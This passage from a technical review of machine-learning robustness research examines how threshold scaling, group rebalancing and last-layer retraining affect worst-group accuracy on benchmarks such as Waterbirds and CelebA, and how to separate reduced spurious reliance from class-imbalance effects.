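| Waterbirds, Wei and colleagues | 70.7% | 77.1% | 89.9% | 34% |

On CelebA, the scaled ERM model matched the 79.7% worst-group accuracy of JTT, a method that trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. Scaling lowered average accuracy by 4.7 points on CelebA, but only from 98.1% to 98.0% on Waterbirds, where the average was weighted by training proportions.

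The group sizes may explain why the datasets differ. In CelebA's training set, men make up only 6% of the people with blond hair, but women make up 52% of those with other hair. Only blond men are rare within their class, so an ERM model probably has higher accuracy on the other groups, and lowering the threshold for "blond" can trade some of that for accuracy on blond men. In Waterbirds, 5% of the images in each class have the unusual background. Lowering the threshold for "waterbird" raises accuracy on waterbirds on land but reduces it on landbirds on water, which the background already makes harder to classify.

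The group means fit this explanation. On Waterbirds, scaling raised WGA by 6.5 points but the group mean by only 0.5, so it mostly moved errors from one group to another. On CelebA, scaling raised the group mean by 7.9 points.

Wei and colleagues also scaled a model whose last layer they had retrained on group-balanced data. Its WGA on Waterbirds was 92.0% both before and after scaling, so balanced retraining had evidently left no threshold error for the constant to correct.

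Outside these benchmarks, a single threshold can have very little effect. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tests corrections for early warning systems that flag students. One method tunes a single threshold for a mixture of fairness and accuracy. Accuracy stayed between 83.7% and 84.0% across all settings. The paper describes the method as weak because one threshold cannot equalize how often groups with different base rates receive a positive prediction. Equalizing these rates is a different goal from raising WGA, but the limitation is similar to the one on Waterbirds, where groups that need different corrections share one threshold.

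Threshold changes can also lower WGA. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, audited models that predict outcomes such as income and employment from US census data. Giving each demographic group its own threshold to equalize error rates lowered WGA over combinations of race and sex by 13.3 points. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two labels equal weight within each group, fell by only 3.2 points for the worst group, so about three quarters of the apparent harm to that group came from measuring it with plain accuracy. Unlike the groups in Waterbirds and CelebA, these groups contain people with both labels, so their accuracy also depends on how common each label is.

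### Thresholds that depend on the attribute

Before these studies, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) asked in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* whether very large networks do poorly on the worst group because of their features or because of the final classification step. In ERM models, they found that examples from the same group lay fairly close together in the networks' internal features, and that the groups' scores differed by a consistent shift. The models had the information needed to classify the rare group, but its scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold used for all groups.

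Menon and colleagues proposed two corrections that leave the backbone unchanged. One retrains the final layer, for example on data with fewer examples from the large groups. The other replaces the common threshold with a threshold $t_{a(x)}$ that depends on the attribute $a$ of the image $x$ and is chosen using validation data. They found both competitive with methods that change training. With these corrections, larger networks could have lower worst-group error, whereas Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had found that larger reweighted networks without them had higher worst-group error. This suggests that at least part of the harm from size came from the final classification step.

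An attribute-dependent threshold differs in kind from one constant per class. In the worked model of the previous section, the score was $s = cy + ba + \varepsilon$, with core strength $c$ and reliance $b$. The best common threshold gives a WGA of $\Phi(c - |b|)$. Now set the threshold to $t_a = ba$, so that it is high on water and low on land. A waterbird is correct when

$$c + ba + \varepsilon > ba, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c + \varepsilon > 0$$

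and this has probability $\Phi(c)$ on either background. The same holds for landbirds. With $c = 2$ and $b = 1$, WGA rises from 84.1% with the best common threshold to 97.7%, although the score still contains the whole background term. The correction uses the attribute to cancel the attribute.

Whether reliance has fallen then depends on where the system gets the attribute. If it detects the background in the image, moving a bird from land to water raises the score and the threshold together, and the decision stays the same. The decisions no longer rely on the background, even though the system has to recognize it to make them. If the attribute comes from a separate record, such as the camera or sensor type, a change in the image alone moves the score but not the threshold. Wei and colleagues describe a variant of their method for data with such records, with a separate set of constants for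 each attribute value.

Seo and Han's second method falls between common and attribute-dependent thresholds. It clusters images by the similarity of their features, chooses separate constants for each cluster, and gives a test image the constants of its cluster. On CelebA this raised the ERM model to 87.2%, 4.4 points higher than with a single set of constants. The method never receives a test image's gender, but the constants can still vary with gender if the clusters separate men from women, which the grouping that Menon and colleagues saw makes plausible. When Seo and Han scaled by an estimate of the attribute instead, the ERM model reached 88.5%, the same as group DRO without scaling. They acknowledge that their approach does not learn a debiased representation.

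The rise to 82.8% is the clearer evidence that WGA can improve greatly while reliance on gender stays the same. The further rise to 87.2% or 88.5% may come partly from gender having less effect on the decisions, because the correction can depend on gender.

More recent work has applied group-specific corrections to other data and models. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) recommends separate thresholds for protected groups as the first remedy for imbalanced data, before generating artificial examples, because thresholds "directly optimize the target metric". This is a good reason to use them in deployment, but it also makes a higher score weak evidence about the underlying model.

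*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) moves the correction into training. It uses fixed image features from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The method first trains a deliberately biased classifier and uses its mistakes to guess which images belong to minority groups. It then trains a linear layer to predict these guessed groups, adding to each group's score a term proportional to the logarithm of the group's frequency. This term is lower for rare groups, so the layer must learn higher scores for them. The method then sums the group weights within each class to produce a classifier that needs no group information for new images. The paper proves that the ideal version of this procedure minimizes the mean error over groups. A stronger adjustment lowered average accuracy.

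This method fits new weights, so it can change the direction in which the classifier separates the classes as well as the threshold, even though its formula resembles a threshold correction. The same is true of *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022), which adjusts the scores inside the training loss so that minority examples end up further from the boundary.

### Comparing methods at matched thresholds

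If a method's WGA depends on where its threshold happens to fall, a fairer comparison considers every threshold. Seo and Han propose a summary of this kind, robust coverage. Each choice $s$ of constants gives one pair of average accuracy and WGA. For each required level $\alpha$ of average accuracy, take the highest WGA among the choices that meet it, and then find the area under the resulting curve:

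$$\text{robust coverage} = \int_0^1 \max_s \{\mathrm{WGA}(s) : \mathrm{average}(s) \ge \alpha\}\, d\alpha$$

If the two settings of the ERM model on CelebA were the only ones available, the curve would stay at 82.1% until the required average passed 92.2%, drop to 45.0% and stay there until 95.8%, and then be zero. The area under it would be $0.922 \times 0.821 + 0.036 \times 0.450 = 0.773$.

Robust coverage removes the advantage a model gets from a better-placed threshold. It still cannot distinguish lower reliance on the spurious feature from a stronger core signal, because both improve the attainable trade-off. It also gives most of its weight to average-accuracy requirements that nobody would set. In the example, 0.757 of the 0.773 comes from average accuracies below 92.2%, where the best WGA is constant. Only 0.016 comes from the range where a user has to trade average accuracy against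 WGA. The figure therefore mostly reflects the highest WGA that any threshold can reach.

Wei and colleagues instead vary the group proportions and report the lowest accuracy over all mixtures within a distance $\delta$ of equal proportions. At $\delta = 0$ this is the mean of the group accuracies, and for a large enough $\delta$ it is WGA. On Waterbirds, scaling improved ERM by 1.6 points at $\delta = 0.1$ and by 6.5 points on WGA. If the proportions change only moderately, scaling would help much less than it helps WGA.

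*A Free Knob* (2026) reports the same problem in short-term weather forecasting. Its forecasts count as correct when they put rainfall on the right side of a fixed threshold, so a model can score better just by predicting larger amounts. Recalibration, which rescales the forecasts without changing their order, accounts for 88% to 106% of one model's raw gain over another. A share above 100% means that the other model was ahead after recalibration. The paper recommends fitting such a correction to each model separately on held-out data before comparing them. It also notes that predicting the right amount of rain is a real skill, so the part of the gain due to calibration has some value. For image classifiers, the equivalent control is to scale both the baseline and the new method, as Seo and Han did with ERM and group DRO.

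Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, add a comparison with random noise. They tested three vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions, and withheld a model's prediction when its confidence fell below a threshold. They measured the coverage gap, which is the share of all images that keep their predictions minus the share in the group where the fewest do, proportionally. The weights and the predicted labels never changed.

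Sahoo and colleagues measured confidence either by the margin, which is the difference between the two highest class scores, or by the highest score alone. On Waterbirds, with a threshold meant to let through 80% of images, the margin produced gaps between groups of 13.3, 22.0 and 15.6 points in the three models. The highest score reduced these to 4.2, 4.0 and 6.2. However, the error rate in the worst group did not clearly change, and the overall error rate among answered images rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. When the researchers put the same birds on different backgrounds, the margin shifted. The groups looked more alike because a different score was used to select images, while the models still responded to the background.

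Random noise would also even out the groups, since a random confidence score doesn't depend on the group. Sahoo and colleagues therefore mixed increasing amounts of noise into the margin and checked whether the highest score did better than the noisy versions. It did on Waterbirds, but on NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in six kinds of surroundings, one of the noisy margins did at least as well for one of the three models on both the coverage gap and the error rate. The highest score also raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points across the three models.

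### The gap that remains after scaling

Even with scaling, ERM remains behind group DRO. Group DRO still leads by 6.9 points on CelebA when both models have tuned constants. On Waterbirds it leads by 12.7 points, and the lead would probably be slightly larger if Wei and colleagues had scaled group DRO as well. A common threshold cannot explain these differences. Apart from chance and imperfect tuning on the validation set, they must come from the scores themselves, so group DRO changed something about how the network orders the images.

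The remainder does not show which change occurred. In the worked model, the CelebA worst-group accuracies of 82.8% and 89.7% correspond to $c - |b|$ values of 0.95 and 1.26. The difference of about 0.3 could come from less reliance on the spurious feature, a stronger core signal or both. The accuracy gap is also only about twelve photographs if blond men are the worst group in both models.

The rest of the gain does not have to come from better features either. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps the features of an ordinarily trained (ERM) model and retrains its last layer on data where the correlation does not hold. In figures that *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reproduces, DFR's worst-group accuracy is 88.3% on CelebA, close to group DRO's 88.9%, and 92.9% on Waterbirds, above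 group DRO's 91.4%.

A new last layer can still lower a model's reliance on the background by giving less weight to features that encode it. Retraining also does more than correct for differences in class size. Hill and colleagues kept the two classes equally large throughout, yet they found gains that they traced to the group balance of the held-out data.

Seo and Han's estimated-attribute result allows a rough check on the CelebA remainder. If their correction cancels the attribute completely, its 88.5% WGA equals $\Phi(c)$, so the ERM model has a core strength of 1.20 and a reliance of 0.25. Removing that reliance while keeping the same core signal would raise the best attainable WGA from 82.8% to 88.5%, so lower reliance could account for most of the gap to group DRO's 89.7%. But the calculation assumes that blond hair is equally easy to recognize on men and women. A group DRO model with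 unchanged reliance and a core strength of 1.51 would also reach 89.7%.

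## Experiments that rebalance classes or groups in training

Rebalancing, unlike scaling, changes how much each class or group counts in training. There are three ways to do it. Subsampling discards examples from the larger classes until every class is the size of the smallest. Resampling keeps every example but draws those from smaller classes more often, so that each batch contains equal numbers from each class on average. Loss reweighting draws examples as usual and multiplies the loss on those from smaller classes by a constant. Resampling and loss reweighting give the same training loss on average. The names vary between papers, and Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean resampling.

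Each technique can balance either classes, which requires only class labels, or groups, which also requires an attribute label for every training example. The table shows what remains of the two image datasets after subsampling.

| Group | Full training set | Classes equal | Groups equal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Waterbirds** | | | |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 56 |
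| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 56 |
| **CelebA** | | | |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Men with other hair | 66,874 | 11,717 | 1,387 |
| Women with other hair | 71,629 | 12,550 | 1,387 |

Equalizing the classes brings the groups closer in size but does not weaken the spurious correlation. In the middle column, 95% of the birds of each kind are still on their usual background. In CelebA, the odds of being blond are 15 times as high for women as for men, both before and after class balancing.

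Bayes' rule shows what this means for an ideal classifier, one that returns the true probability of each class given the image $x$:

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid x)}{P(\text{landbird} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{landbird})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{waterbird})}{p(x \mid \text{landbird})}$$

Class balancing changes only the first factor on the right. It multiplies the odds for every image by the same number, 3.3 for Waterbirds, so it amounts to the class-specific scaling of the previous section. Group balancing also changes the second factor, because it changes how often each class appears on each background. If the bird and the background are independent within each class, a water background adds $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ to the log-odds of "waterbird" in the original data, and a land background subtracts as much. After group balancing, both terms are $\log(0.5/0.5)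 = 0$, so an ideal classifier would ignore the background. Group balancing can therefore lower reliance on the background, which a threshold shift cannot do.

In a simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, a trained model changed in the same way as the ideal classifier. The data had one core feature, one spurious feature that was easier to learn, and 1,200 noise features. A linear model trained with ERM used the spurious feature for the majority examples and memorized the minority examples through the noise. After group subsampling, the model used the core feature and discarded the spurious one. Group resampling also worked, but only when training stopped early.

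However, balancing does not always isolate the core feature. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) analysed which causal relations between inputs, labels and other factors allow balancing to produce a robust model. In many cases, balancing the data was not equivalent to removing only the unwanted dependency, and it could interfere with other corrections such as regularization.

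### Simple balancing on four datasets

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing with more elaborate methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions.

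For each method on each dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and stopping time by validation WGA, so even the methods that train without attribute labels needed those labels for selection. The table gives mean test WGA.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
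|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| JTT | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class resampling | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Group resampling | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

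On CelebA, class resampling accounts for 3.2 of the 7.2 points by which group DRO beats ERM. A reader who saw only the 7.2-point gain might attribute all of it to removing the gender cue, although balancing the classes leaves that cue as informative as before. On Waterbirds, class resampling accounts for only 0.6 of the 3.6 points that group subsampling gains. Threshold scaling also had a much smaller effect on Waterbirds, which fits the idea that class balancing mostly moves the threshold.

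These shares are rough. On CelebA, the standard deviation across runs was 3.7 points for ERM and 2.2 for class resampling. A significance test showed no clear differences among the methods without attribute labels, except that class subsampling did worse on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, class subsampling scored 2.7 points below ERM, although the classes are already almost equal and it discards only 309 of 206,175 pairs. Losing 0.15% of the data can hardly explain that gap, which is probably mostly due to chance in training and tuning.

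Simple balancing works well with one clear exception, MultiNLI, where group DRO leads by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the negation cue is too mild for a remedy as drastic as balancing the groups. Only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word in the second sentence, so a model must learn other features anyway, and group subsampling keeps just 9,126 pairs. Group DRO can adjust the group weights without making them equal. Its advantage over balancing may therefore come from learning more about the core feature, and the scores alone do not show that it relies less on negation.

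Regularization also affects the comparison. Restricting it to models with weak regularization and no early stopping lowered average WGA over the four datasets by 12 points for group resampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling. This fits the theory that reweighting separable data does not move a linear model's final boundary, while discarding examples can.

### When class balancing fails

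In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested class balancing without careful tuning. They fine-tuned pretrained image and language models until they fitted the training data closely, without early stopping, and trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual. On CelebA and CivilComments, WGA under class resampling and loss reweighting collapsed during training, until it was no better than without balancing. They believe that the models overfitted the smallest group. In CelebA, resampling draws each blond man 5.7 times as often as each person with other hair, so a long run repeats the same 1,387 photographs of blond men many times.

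Class subsampling avoids this repetition but can discard examples from small groups. It helped on CelebA because it kept all the blond men and removed only people with other hair, among whom men and women are almost equally common. It lowered WGA on Waterbirds because it cut the landbirds on water from 184 to 56. Idrissi and colleagues had advised against class subsampling altogether, but LaBonte and colleagues conclude that it works unless the larger class contains a small minority group.

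They also combined the two techniques by discarding part of the larger class and then resampling the rest to equal proportions. On Waterbirds, a subset with two landbirds per waterbird gave a WGA of 81.1%, against 79.9% for resampling alone. On CivilComments, a ratio of three to one gave the best result, 77.6%. Subsampling alone was best on CelebA, at 74.1%.

The balancing technique also changed how WGA varied with model size. Larger pretrained models generally had higher WGA with a suitable technique, but the trend was flat or negative with an unsuitable technique or no balancing. All the techniques have the same aim and use the same labels, so large differences in WGA can come from how a network memorizes rare examples, even when the spurious correlation in the data is the same.

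Reweighting can also create a gap between groups. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), the groups differ in how common the positive label is. Before reweighting, one decision tree missed positive cases at almost the same rate in both groups, with a gap of 0.3 points. Reweighting produced a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points across all the classifiers and conditions, so the shift was not visible in the average.

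### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Group balancing discards most of the training set or repeats its rarest examples, and either can damage the features a network learns. Last-layer retraining avoids this because the backbone is first trained on the full training set with ERM, and only the new head is trained on held-out data. In DFR, the held-out data contain equal numbers of examples from each group. The smallest of the four Waterbirds validation groups has 133 images, so each new head is trained on 532.

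In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fitted ten such heads to different random subsets, using a penalty that lets a head drop irrelevant features, and averaged them. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with ERM by 18.0 points on Waterbirds and 41.4 points on CelebA. It rose from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

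They explain the gains by showing that networks trained with ERM had already learned the core feature. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds images had a WGA of 73.8% on the usual test images, but 93.7% on the same birds against a plain grey background. For a network trained without any minority examples, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. The backbone could recognize the birds, but the head gave too much weight to the background. They also found that the network's score for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which supports the additive form of the earlier worked model.

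Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a new head lowers reliance on spurious correlations outside the benchmarks, using networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training the head on images that combined objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images and reduced it only slightly on ordinary ones.

They then used images whose shape belongs to one class and whose texture belongs to another. The original network followed the shape in 21.4% of these images. A head trained on images with altered textures followed it in 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A head trained on both altered and ordinary images followed the shape in 30.6%, with an ordinary accuracy of 74.5%. Training a new head therefore reduced reliance on texture without changing the backbone, although texture still decided most cases.

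A retrained last layer can use only the features that reach it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes in earlier layers. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers and found that this significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Why last-layer retraining helps

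*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) split the original data at random, trained a network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, with class balancing in both stages. WGA improved substantially on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments compared with ordinary training on all the data. The paper called this puzzling improvement a "free lunch" because the 5% had the same group imbalance as the 95% and the method used no extra data or annotations.

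Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which training pulls the features of all examples in a class towards the class mean. The majority groups dominate that mean, so a head trained on collapsed features might classify the minority groups poorly. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, and a head fitted to them might learn a better boundary, the one with the largest margin.

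To test the idea, they measured how widely features spread within each class relative to the distance between the class means. Collapse would bring this ratio to zero. Instead, it dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual training. The values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other on all four datasets. The evidence on margins described earlier did not support the hypothesis either, and they rejected it.

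In their second experiment, they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and the held-out data, and kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM models on the held-out examples. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data, and it did worse than ERM when the held-out ratio was lower.

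The WGA of a retrained model was also close to that of an ERM model trained at the same ratio as the retrained model's held-out data. The correlation between the two averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it averaged about 0.74 and fell to 0.35 at one of the five ratios, so the explanation fits that dataset less closely. MultiNLI also differed, since WGA declined as the groups approached equal size.

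The pattern also held at the benchmarks' normal proportions. Without class balancing, retraining on data with the same group mix was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it. A transformer-based image model gave matching results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Hill and colleagues therefore attribute earlier successes mainly to implicit group balancing, in which a procedure evens out the groups without using attribute labels. The Waterbirds validation set, for example, has 467 landbirds on land, 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. Class balancing cuts the landbirds to the number of waterbirds, which leaves about 133 images in every group. This is almost the same as DFR, because Sagawa and colleagues had already balanced the backgrounds within each class.

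On CelebA, the same step only raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. The groups are closer in size, but gender still predicts hair color as strongly as before, so any gain may come from the threshold. Implicit balancing can therefore weaken the correlation on one dataset and do little more than correct for class size on another.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) balances groups within a class. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $\beta_y e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$, where $\beta_y$ corrects for class size, $\hat{p}$ is the ERM model's probability for the correct class, and $\gamma$ is a tuned constant. At $\gamma = 0$, only the class correction remains. Suppose a class has 95 bias-aligned examples with $\hat{p} = 0.95$ and 5 bias-conflicting examples with $\hat{p} = 0.20$. With $\gamma = 4$, each conflicting example gets $e^{3} \approx 20$ times the weight of an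 aligned one, so the 5 examples together count slightly more than the 95. This weakens the correlation, although nobody has labelled the attribute.

They attribute the "free lunch" on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. The earlier experiments had trained the ERM models with class resampling, which collapses on these datasets, and retraining the head reversed the collapse. They attribute the Waterbirds result to retraining on half of the validation set. This does not explain the experiment with the 95% and 5% split, which used no separate held-out set. Some combinations of balancing techniques also beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation, so group balance may not be the full explanation.

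### Baselines for a claimed correction

A new correction should first outperform an ERM model with the same network, tuning effort and access to validation labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that detects likely minority examples in Waterbirds and uses them to rebalance the data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. The gain is large, but the result is below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got from well-tuned ERM.

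The next comparisons are ERM with tuned class constants, as Seo and Han used, and the best of several class-balancing techniques, with the stopping time tuned for each. Several techniques are needed because any one of them can fail on a given dataset. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* reports a correction to a fixed model that raises WGA on CelebA from 43.4% to 53.8%. Wei and colleagues' experiment showed that a threshold change can raise WGA on CelebA by well over ten points, although choosing their constant required group labels, which the newer method does not need.

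Methods that use attribute labels in training should also beat group subsampling and group resampling. If a method uses those labels only on validation data, it is fairer to compare it with DFR on the same data. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has these labels should train on them instead of using them only to choose settings.

Methods that infer the weights of individual examples need a more specific control. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives blond men in CelebA an average weight of 12.7, where 1 is the weight in ordinary training. Class balancing would give them 3.4 and full group balancing 29.3, so the method partly balances the groups. Its weights also vary within each group. A control that gives every example its group's average weight would show whether this variation helps.

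A method that beats all these baselines does something that rebalancing does not, such as strengthening the core feature or further reducing reliance on the spurious one. A method that only matches group subsampling or DFR may still have reduced that reliance, because group balancing can also reduce it.

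## Separating spurious correlation from class and attribute imbalance

Rebalancing can raise WGA by correcting for unequal classes, by weakening the link between attribute and label, or by giving the network more examples of a rare attribute value. Only the second removes the incentive to use the spurious attribute. *Change is Hard*, a large benchmark study from 2023, gives a formula that separates the three influences and measures of how strong each one is in a dataset.

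### Splitting a prediction into three terms

Bayes' rule gives the probability of label $y$ for an image $x$ as $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)/P(x)$. The framework assumes that the core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ and the attribute $a$ together describe the image completely, so the pair can stand in for $x$. Each joint probability then splits in two:

$$P(x_{\text{core}}, a \mid y) = P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)\,P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}), \qquad P(x_{\text{core}}, a) = P(x_{\text{core}})\,P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$$

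Substituting these into Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \times \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

Suppose a Waterbirds photograph is so blurred that the bird gives no information about its class, which makes the core term 1. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training set, and 95.0% of them have a water background, compared with 25.9% of all images. On water the attribute term is 0.950/0.259 = 3.67, and multiplying it by 23.2% gives an 85% probability of "waterbird". On land the attribute term is 0.068 and the probability is 1.6%.

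*Change is Hard* uses the formula to define four basic shifts between training and test data.

| Shift | In training | In the test data | Term affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value is much more common with one label than overall | It is equally common with every label | Attribute |
| Attribute imbalance | Within each label, one attribute value is much more common than another | The values are equally common | Attribute |
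| Class imbalance | One label is much more common than another | The labels are equally common | Class |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute value never occurs | It occurs | Attribute |

Waterbirds and CelebA have no class shift in the literal sense, since their test sets have nearly the same class proportions as their training sets. But worst-group accuracy does not weight groups by size, so errors on a rare class count as heavily as they would if the classes were the same size.

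### What each shift does alone

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, give equations for an idealized classifier trained on any mix of groups. The core feature and the attribute are each represented by normally distributed measurements, and the classifier is the linear one with the highest training accuracy on unlimited data. The table gives the solutions when the core feature and the attribute are equally easy to read from their measurements, at the signal strength Pan and colleagues use in their examples. In each of the middle three rows, one proportion is 90 to 10 and everything else is balanced.

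| Training data | Group accuracies | WGA | Weight on attribute, relative to core |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fully balanced | 92.1% in every group | 92.1% | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | Aligned 96.7%, conflicting 78.7% | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Class imbalance | Common class 98.6%, rare class 73.8% | 73.8% | 0 |
| Attribute imbalance | 92.1% in every group | 92.1% | 0 |
| One attribute value absent from both classes | 92.1% in every group | 92.1% | 0 |

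The classifier with the lowest WGA does not use the attribute. Moving its threshold would bring its WGA back to 92.1%, whereas no common threshold would help the classifier trained under the spurious correlation.

Attribute imbalance has no effect in the formula, which conflicts with the claim in *Change is Hard* that it lowers a model's confidence on rare attribute values. The paper notes that an attribute independent of the label has an attribute term of 1. If 90% of the photographs of each kind of bird were taken by day, the term would be 0.9/0.9 for day and 0.1/0.1 for night. The harm must therefore come from something outside the formula, such as a core feature that looks different at night and that the network has had too few night photographs to learn. WGA can then be low without any reliance on the attribute, as in the earlier example of groups that differ in difficulty. A missing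 attribute value can have the same effect. But if the value is missing for only one label, the attribute predicts the label, which is an extreme case of spurious correlation.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of imbalance in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* by varying one subgroup's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. In one experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Its accuracy on red and green digits hardly depended on how many of each color it had trained on, even when one color was absent. But its accuracy on digits below five and on digits above five fell sharply as each group's share fell. The subgroups had equal class proportions and equal initial accuracy, so neither could explain the difference.

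Alloula and colleagues argue that a subgroup's share matters only if the network represents its examples differently from other examples with the same label. They measured this difference with total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between the colors. They also prove a limit for networks with a fixed backbone. If the distance between subgroups is at most $\varepsilon$ within each label, changing the subgroup shares can change a subgroup's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy.

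The pattern also held on medical images and online comments. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, while a skin-lesion model lost almost 10% in accuracy on images from a source absent from its training data. In these cases, a low score for a rare subgroup reflects core features the model never learned well, and a higher score after rebalancing need not mean that the model stopped relying on a spurious cue.

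### Measuring the shifts in Waterbirds and CelebA

To measure class imbalance, *Change is Hard* uses normalized label entropy, which is 1 when all classes are equally common and approaches 0 as one class takes over:

$$\text{norm}\,H(Y) = \frac{-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)}{\log(\text{number of classes})}$$

With two classes and logarithms to base 2, the denominator is 1. The same formula applied to the attribute measures attribute imbalance. For spurious correlation, the measure is normalized mutual information:

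$$\text{norm}\,I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}, \qquad I(A;Y) = H(A) + H(Y) - H(A,Y)$$

Here $H(A,Y)$ is the entropy of the four group shares. The result is 0 if the attribute and label are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For attribute generalization, the paper checks whether the test set has a subgroup that the training set lacks.

The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, with 3,554 images on land backgrounds and 1,241 on water. The label entropy is $0.768 \times 0.381 + 0.232 \times 2.107 = 0.782$ bits. The other figures, also in bits, are computed the same way from the group counts given at the start.

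| Quantity | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label entropy, $H(Y)$ | 0.7817 | 0.6076 |
| Attribute entropy, $H(A)$ | 0.8249 | 0.9812 |
| Joint entropy, $H(A,Y)$ | 1.0683 | 1.5049 |
| Mutual information, $I(A;Y)$ | 0.5383 | 0.0839 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The normalized values agree with the published ones to two decimals: 0.67 and 0.78 for Waterbirds, and 0.11 and 0.61 for CelebA. The paper's unnormalized mutual information, 0.37 for Waterbirds and 0.06 for CelebA, looks different because it uses natural logarithms, while the paper's entropies use base 2. Combining the printed figures without converting them gives 0.46 for Waterbirds instead of 0.67.

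CelebA thus has a much weaker link between attribute and label but more unequal classes, which helps explain why moving the threshold raised WGA so much more there. Given only the attribute, the odds of CelebA's rarer label, "blond", are 1 to 48 for men and 1 to 3.1 for women. Both are against "blond", so moving the threshold in its favor corrects both. In Waterbirds, the odds of the rarer label, "waterbird", are 1 to 62 on land but 5.7 to 1 on water, so no single threshold change can correct both.

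Normalized mutual information can be low even when the cue is harmful. It falls when the classes become unequal in size, even if the attribute stays just as common within each class. Equalizing the sizes of CelebA's classes while keeping the share of women in each the same would raise the measure from 0.11 to 0.20.

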